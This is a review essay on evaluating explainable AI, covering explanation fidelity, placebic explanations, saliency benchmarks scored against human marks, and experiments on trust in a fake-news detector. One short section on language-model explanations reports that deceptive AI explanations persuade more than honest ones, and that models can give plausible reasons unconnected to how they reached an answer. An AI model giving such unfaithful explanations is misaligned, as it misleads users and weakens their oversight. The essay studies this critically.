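User studies give misleading results when the explanations they test are unfaithful to the model. For example, the detector might flag a story because of the website that published it, while the explainer highlights emotional words in the headline. Readers may find the explanation clear and conclude that the detector recognises emotional language. Their ratings and mental models would then be based on something the detector doesn't do.

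When an explanation seems odd, people can't reliably tell by looking closely whether the explainer has failed or the model itself is flawed, according to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025).

Herman (2017) warned in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that human ratings may even favour the less faithful explanation. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some fidelity to suit the user. People tend to trust explanations that match their expectations, so if their expectations are wrong, they can give high ratings to explanations that contain the same error. Journals could make this worse by publishing the methods with the best ratings, which other researchers then copy.

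Herman's paper makes its argument without an experiment, but *How do I fool you?* (2019) provides some evidence for it. The study asked 41 domain experts whether they trusted a model that used race and gender. Only 9.1% of those who saw how the model actually worked trusted it. Explanations that left out race and gender misled people into trusting the same model.

Herman proposed two remedies. One is to produce the most faithful explanation first, test it numerically, and simplify it for users as a separate step. For example, a researcher could fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut it to ten. The other is to state the user's influence openly by adding a term to the quantity that the explainer minimises:

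C · Σ (y_user(xᵢ) − y_expl(xᵢ))²

Here y_user is the output the user expects for input xᵢ, y_expl is the output the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. A larger C brings the explanation closer to what the user expects. Herman concedes that measuring what users know requires substantial resources and is always incomplete.

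The framework is closer to the first remedy because it puts a fidelity test before any user study. But a team may simplify its explanations after that test, as the news team did when it changed its cut-off for displaying words in response to user feedback. Mohseni and colleagues tell designers to check how interface changes affect users' experience and understanding, but they don't tell them to repeat the fidelity test, which a team should do on the version that people will see.

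### Choosing a baseline

The result of a user study also depends on what the researchers compare the explanation with. Most studies in the survey used the same system without explanations as the baseline. A few added a condition with no AI, which shows whether the predictions themselves help people.

Mohseni and colleagues also discuss "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but carry no information. The idea comes from an experiment by Langer and colleagues on 120 people about to use a library's copier. When a researcher asked to go first with a few pages, 60% agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, almost the same as the 94% who agreed when the researcher's reason was being in a rush.

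*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) compared no explanations, placebic explanations and real explanations in a mock nutrition app, with ten people in each group. The placebic explanations included the statement that the app needed personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". On a five-point scale, the median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. The placebic and real groups had the same median on the other four statements about trust.

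Behaviour followed a similar pattern. Participants chose meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody chose it in the group without explanations, but four people did in each of the other groups. These figures are only suggestive, because the groups were tiny and everyone had an IT background, but they are still a good reason to include a placebo explanation. Comparing real explanations only with no explanation can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of being given any reason at all.

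Comparing explanations with placebos can also show that an explanation's content matters. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who solved chess puzzles with an AI assistant did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebo explanations. The evidence on trust is split. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a review of user studies, reports that about half the papers comparing explanations with no explanation or a placebo found that explanations increased trust, while the other half could not confirm this.

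### How researchers evaluate explanations now

Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives few details for each step and had been tried on only one project. Choosing a measure has since become harder. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, and fidelity is only one of the seven qualities these metrics assess. Gipiškis and Kurasova, who examined eleven surveys, report that researchers use the same name for different metrics and different names for the same property. They propose that anyone who introduces a metric publish a card stating what it measures, when it fails and how a method could score well on it without improving.

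User studies remain uncommon. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 XAI papers and identified only 128, or 0.7%, that tested explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" but not "user study". They also cite a review of about 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five involved users. Many of the 128 studies were weak. Thirteen didn't report the number of participants, and some researchers simply asked people whether an explanation was explainable.

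In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies, building on the survey's user groups. Fifty-six studies tested only AI novices, and none tested AI experts. Only four of the 28 questionnaires used questions that earlier research had even partly validated. Mangold and colleagues argue that evaluations with experts need non-technical measures too, since experts also have feelings and limited attention. This is a fair criticism of the survey's emphasis, though Mohseni and colleagues recommend studying experts' satisfaction and say trust may matter to experts.

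Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 healthcare studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and concluded that existing frameworks group measures sensibly but don't specify when to use each one. This criticism is a little harsh on Mohseni's framework, which links measures to stages of design, but a hospital would still need more specific advice on what to measure for its own doctors and patients.

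### Explanations written by language models

Large language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, for example by writing out a chain of reasoning, and much of the survey's scheme still applies to these explanations. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) evaluates them by how easy they are to understand, how well users can adjust them, how plausible they seem and how faithful they are. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) recommends combining tests without users, simplified tasks for lay people and studies of real users at work.

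Fidelity needs at least as much attention here, because people easily believe fluent text. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) states its main finding in its title. Agreement with human reasoning is one of four metrics in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025), but it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a model can give the reason a person would give after reaching its answer in some other way.

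The separation between the inner and middle layers is harder to maintain with a language model. With a saliency map, an explainer calculates the scores and a designer then decides how to display them. A language model produces the content and wording of its explanation together, so a team can't easily test a complete explanation first and simplify it later, and has to test the finished text instead. If a model recommends refusing a loan and gives low income as the reason, the team can raise the income in the application and ask again. If the model still recommends refusal and gives low income as the reason, the explanation is probably not faithful.

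## What did the experiments on explanations and trust find?

Mohseni and co-authors compared saliency maps with the parts of images and texts that people consider important. They also showed people explanations and measured how much those people trusted and followed the system. Odd-looking explanations lowered trust. No experiment showed that people did better with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone.

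### Scoring a saliency map against human judgement

*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) presents a benchmark of 1,100 photographs and 400 texts. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk outlined the areas of each photograph that best explained a named object, such as a cat. In the texts, they selected the words that made a film review positive or negative, or that showed a post was about medicine or electronics.

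Ten people marked each item. The researchers combined the marks into a map that weights each pixel or word by how many people chose it. For photographs, they also deleted marks outside the object's exact outline, to correct for unsteady hands.

A saliency map's error is the average difference between its values and those of the human map. Many earlier evaluations used the object's outline instead, which counts every part of the object equally. Suppose a picture of a cow has only four pixels, and two saliency maps try to explain why a network recognised it:

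| Pixel | People who marked it | Human map | Outline | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ear | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Flank | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Grass | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Map A's error is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.20 against the human map and (0 + 0.4 + 1 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.45 against the outline. The second error is larger mostly because map A leaves out the flank, which few people thought important. Map B's errors are higher, at 0.65 and 0.90. Mohseni and colleagues also distinguish the error of highlighting the grass, which makes an explanation less correct, from the error of missing part of the cow, which makes it less complete.

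The researchers tested the benchmark on 100 photographs of cats and dogs, using Grad-CAM, a technique that produces smooth heatmaps. Scores based on the human map and on the outline had a correlation of 0.90, so the two methods would rank most explanations similarly. The regression line relating the scores differed significantly from the line of equality, and the researchers concluded that the human map contains additional information. That conclusion is too strong, because random noise or a difference in scale would also tilt the line.

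A comparison with human ratings gives better support. The researchers asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 10, how well the heatmaps explained the object. The ratings correlated more strongly with scores from the human map (0.43) than with scores from the outline (0.27).

The ratings also had biases of their own:

- Nobody gave any heatmap less than 3, although several scored below 0.3 out of 1 by both methods. These were pictures with more than one cat or dog where the heatmap marked only one of them.
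- People were stricter about heatmaps that missed part of the animal than about heatmaps that highlighted the background.
- People gave lower ratings to maps from LIME, which highlights blocky patches, than to Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the benchmark scores didn't account for the difference.

Mohseni and colleagues interpret the last result as a possible bias towards a certain visual style. This is uncertain because the two techniques also highlight different areas.

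### Why a faithful explanation can score badly

Suppose the network in the example recognises cows by the grass they stand on. Map B is then faithful and map A is misleading, yet map A has less than a third of map B's error. Mohseni and colleagues state that the benchmark measures agreement with people, not fidelity to the network, and they assume that the explanations have already passed a fidelity test.

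Mohseni and Ragan were less careful in their 2018 preprint, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*. Ten people had marked the important areas of 100 photographs on a tablet, and Mohseni and Ragan compared these marks with LIME's explanations of Google's Inception v3 network. Precision was 0.39 and recall was 0.58, meaning roughly that 39% of the area LIME highlighted was important to people and that LIME highlighted 58% of the important area. They blamed the low precision on LIME highlighting irrelevant regions, but the network may have been using those regions, in which case LIME's explanations were correct.

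In their survey, Mohseni and colleagues mention work by Das and colleagues in which models that answer questions about pictures did not seem to attend to the same regions as people. Deleting people's marks outside an object's outline widens this difference, because it also removes background that someone marked on purpose, such as the rails under a train.

Once an explainer has passed a fidelity test, a poor benchmark score suggests that the model relies on features people consider irrelevant. Engineers would then have a reason to check the training data.

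### What people conclude from odd explanations

An explanation like map B can affect how people judge the system even if it is faithful. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, including Mohseni, tested this in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019) with 60 students.

Each student watched a simulated system label 40 pictures as cats or dogs. The system was right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the rest. Some students saw no explanations, some saw meaningful ones that highlighted features such as eyes and ears, and some saw meaningless ones that highlighted the background or a vague patch of fur. The researchers drew the explanations by hand and checked with 14 other people that the two kinds were clearly different.

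The students then looked at 50 new pictures and predicted whether the system would label each one correctly. Those who had seen meaningless explanations expected significantly fewer correct answers than either of the other groups did. When the researchers asked for a direct estimate of the system's accuracy, these students gave significantly lower estimates than the group without explanations, but not significantly lower than the third group.

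Meaningful explanations did not raise perceived accuracy on either measure compared with no explanations. But the experiment had about ten students for each combination of explanation and accuracy, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

The students who saw meaningless explanations underestimated the system's accuracy, which was the same in every group. But their caution might be sensible outside the experiment, because a classifier that identifies dogs by the lawn behind them could fail on a photo of a dog indoors.

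In an experiment where people searched videos for activities, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) found that inaccurate explanations significantly lowered people's performance and their agreement with the system, compared with accurate explanations and with no explanations.

### The fake news experiment

The largest test of these ideas used the news assistant that Mohseni's team had designed with their framework. For *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), Mohseni, Yang and colleagues recruited 220 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the data from 201, after removing those who rushed or barely used the interface.

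Participants went through a queue of headlines, half of them false, and had to share 12 stories they believed were true. They could also report a story as fake or skip it. Every participant could read related articles under each headline. Before sharing a story, they had to choose at least one article that represented it.

The assistant averaged the predictions of four models trained on headlines from the fact-checking website Snopes and on articles from Google searches. One model read only the headline, and two combined the headline with the articles. The fourth was a set of decision trees that imitated a deep network, which made it possible to show how much the headline, the articles and their sources each contributed. Together the models were right about 74% of the time on test data. For the experiment, the researchers arranged the queue so that the assistant made one mistake after every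 three correct predictions, an accuracy of 75%.

Each person used one of five versions of the interface:

- no assistant
- predictions and confidence scores only
- predictions with important keywords highlighted
- predictions with the importance of each article and source, and the three most important sentences in each article
- predictions with both kinds of explanation

People had to click to see the predictions and explanations. They never learned whether a prediction was correct, because news readers don't usually find out immediately either.

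#### Did people share more true stories?

On average, 68.4% of the stories people shared without an assistant were true, compared with 75.1% for people who had the assistant and both kinds of explanation. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.050). People with both kinds of explanation were also significantly better than those without an assistant at reporting stories that were really fake (p = 0.019). However, they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the predictions.

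The figure of 75.1% is also only about what someone would have scored by ignoring the explanations and sharing every story the assistant labelled true. The assistant made as many mistakes on true stories as on false ones, so three-quarters of the stories it labelled true were true.

#### Did people understand the assistant?

For the last four stories, participants had to guess the assistant's prediction before seeing it. Those with both kinds of explanation guessed correctly 62.2% of the time, compared with 54.7% for those with keywords alone, a significant difference (p = 0.017). Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. None of the groups with explanations differed significantly from the group with predictions only.

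Participants were better at describing the assistant. In their comments, 63.5% of the keyword group wrote that keywords were important, compared with 17.9% of those who saw only predictions. Mohseni and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations improved people's mental models, but judging by the guessing results, the improvement was limited. One participant had twice felt sure of understanding the assistant and then reported, "I believe I only matched one out of four".

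#### Did explanations prevent overtrust?

Overtrust means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. The researchers asked people how accurate they thought the assistant was and measured how often people opened a prediction and then agreed with it.

| Version of the assistant | Average estimate of its accuracy (actual: 75%) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 53% | About 70% |
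| With keywords | 46% | 51% |
| With articles and sources | 59% | About 70% |
| With both | 50% | About 70% |

The keyword group's estimate was significantly lower than that of the group with articles and sources (p = 0.024), the only significant difference reported between estimates. The keyword group also agreed with the assistant significantly less than every other group did (p < 0.001).

Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the keywords helped people avoid overtrust by revealing that the assistant was judging stories by individual words. The results don't establish this, because every group, on average, underestimated the assistant's accuracy, and the keywords moved people's estimates further from the truth.

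The agreement rate doesn't settle the question either, since it counts accepted predictions whether they are correct or wrong. Suppose an assistant makes 75 correct predictions and 25 wrong ones. One person accepts 50 correct predictions and no wrong ones, and another accepts 30 correct and 20 wrong. Both have an agreement rate of 50%, but only the second overtrusts the assistant. The paper doesn't report how often people accepted wrong predictions.

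The measure also counts a prediction that someone never opened as a lack of agreement. The keyword group opened predictions significantly less often than the group with both kinds of explanation, so some of its low agreement may reflect a lack of interest. The paper doesn't report how many of the stories the keyword group shared were true, which would have shown whether the group's caution helped.

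Distrusting a detector that seemed to rely on keywords may still have been reasonable, because such a detector could fail on satire or new topics. In the abstract of the final version, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2021) wrote that participants adjusted their trust "according to their perceptions of model limitations". That wording describes the experiment's findings more accurately than the paper's title does.

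People who were better at guessing the assistant's output also shared more true stories (r = 0.31). This may be because understanding a system helps people notice its mistakes, or because careful people do better at both tasks. The correlation between stated accuracy and agreement was 0.48, so each measure accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. A researcher who used only one of them could easily reach a different conclusion about trust.

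### How trust changed during the task

In *Trust Evolution Over Time in Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020), 160 people did the same news-sharing task and estimated the assistant's accuracy one-third of the way through, two-thirds of the way through and at the end. They saw predictions alone, predictions with keywords, or predictions with the importance of the articles. The researchers sorted the participants into five profiles.

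| Change in estimated accuracy | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Rose, then fell | 36.3% |
| Rose throughout | 23.6% |
| Fell throughout | 21.0% |
| Stayed the same | 10.8% |
| Fell, then rose | 8.3% |

The profiles differed significantly between the three versions of the assistant (p = 0.033). For most people who saw keywords, estimates rose and then fell, while steady increases were more common in the other two groups. A team that tested the keyword version only briefly might therefore have overestimated how much users would eventually trust it.

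Mohseni and colleagues describe the largest group as people who overtrusted the assistant at first and then corrected themselves. But the profiles depend only on whether people's estimates of the assistant's accuracy rose or fell. Someone whose estimates went from 40% to 60% to 50% would belong to this group without ever overestimating it. The paper gives the assistant's accuracy as 66.6%, although one mistake after every three correct predictions is an accuracy of 75%.

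Mohseni's doctoral dissertation, *A Multidisciplinary Design and Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Systems* (2020), also tracked how people's reliance on the assistant changed. These changes did not match the changes in their stated trust. Mohseni suggests that one may lag behind the other because people need time to adapt to a system and form an opinion of it.

### Do explanations reduce overreliance?

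Later research supports the finding that explanations add little benefit beyond predictions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People given AI predictions and explanations did better than people without any AI by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people given only the predictions by 0.09, which is roughly the difference between an average person and someone who does better than 54% of people.

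Even this small advantage may be an overestimate, because it was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations that show important features, those that give similar examples and those that describe what would change the prediction. Similarly, in the fake news experiment, the assistant as a whole gave some benefit, but its explanations gave no clear benefit.

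Haag measured overall performance, which can hide overreliance. In an experiment by Cau and Spano (2025), explanations of individual predictions made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the same explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do. An average over all the participants would hide these opposite effects.

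Explanations may be riskier when they come from language models. According to the review of earlier research in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations alone do not reduce overreliance, and they can increase it because simply seeing an explanation may make people trust a language model more. Most methods for reducing overreliance were designed for decisions with correct and incorrect options, so less is known about how to reduce it in tasks such as writing with an AI.

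Other methods encourage people to think for themselves, such as by making them decide before they see the AI's answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) applies a related idea to fact-checking and measures how people use an AI's predictions when they can see evidence as well as explanations in ordinary language. Mohseni's participants all had related articles to read, even without the assistant, so the explanations may have had less to add.

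Participants also never saw the correct answers, so they couldn't learn from the assistant's mistakes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which builds on a meta-analysis of 74 studies, argues that experiments should include such learning and test its effects. In the fake news task, researchers could tell half the participants after each story whether the assistant was right, then compare how often each half accepts its wrong predictions.
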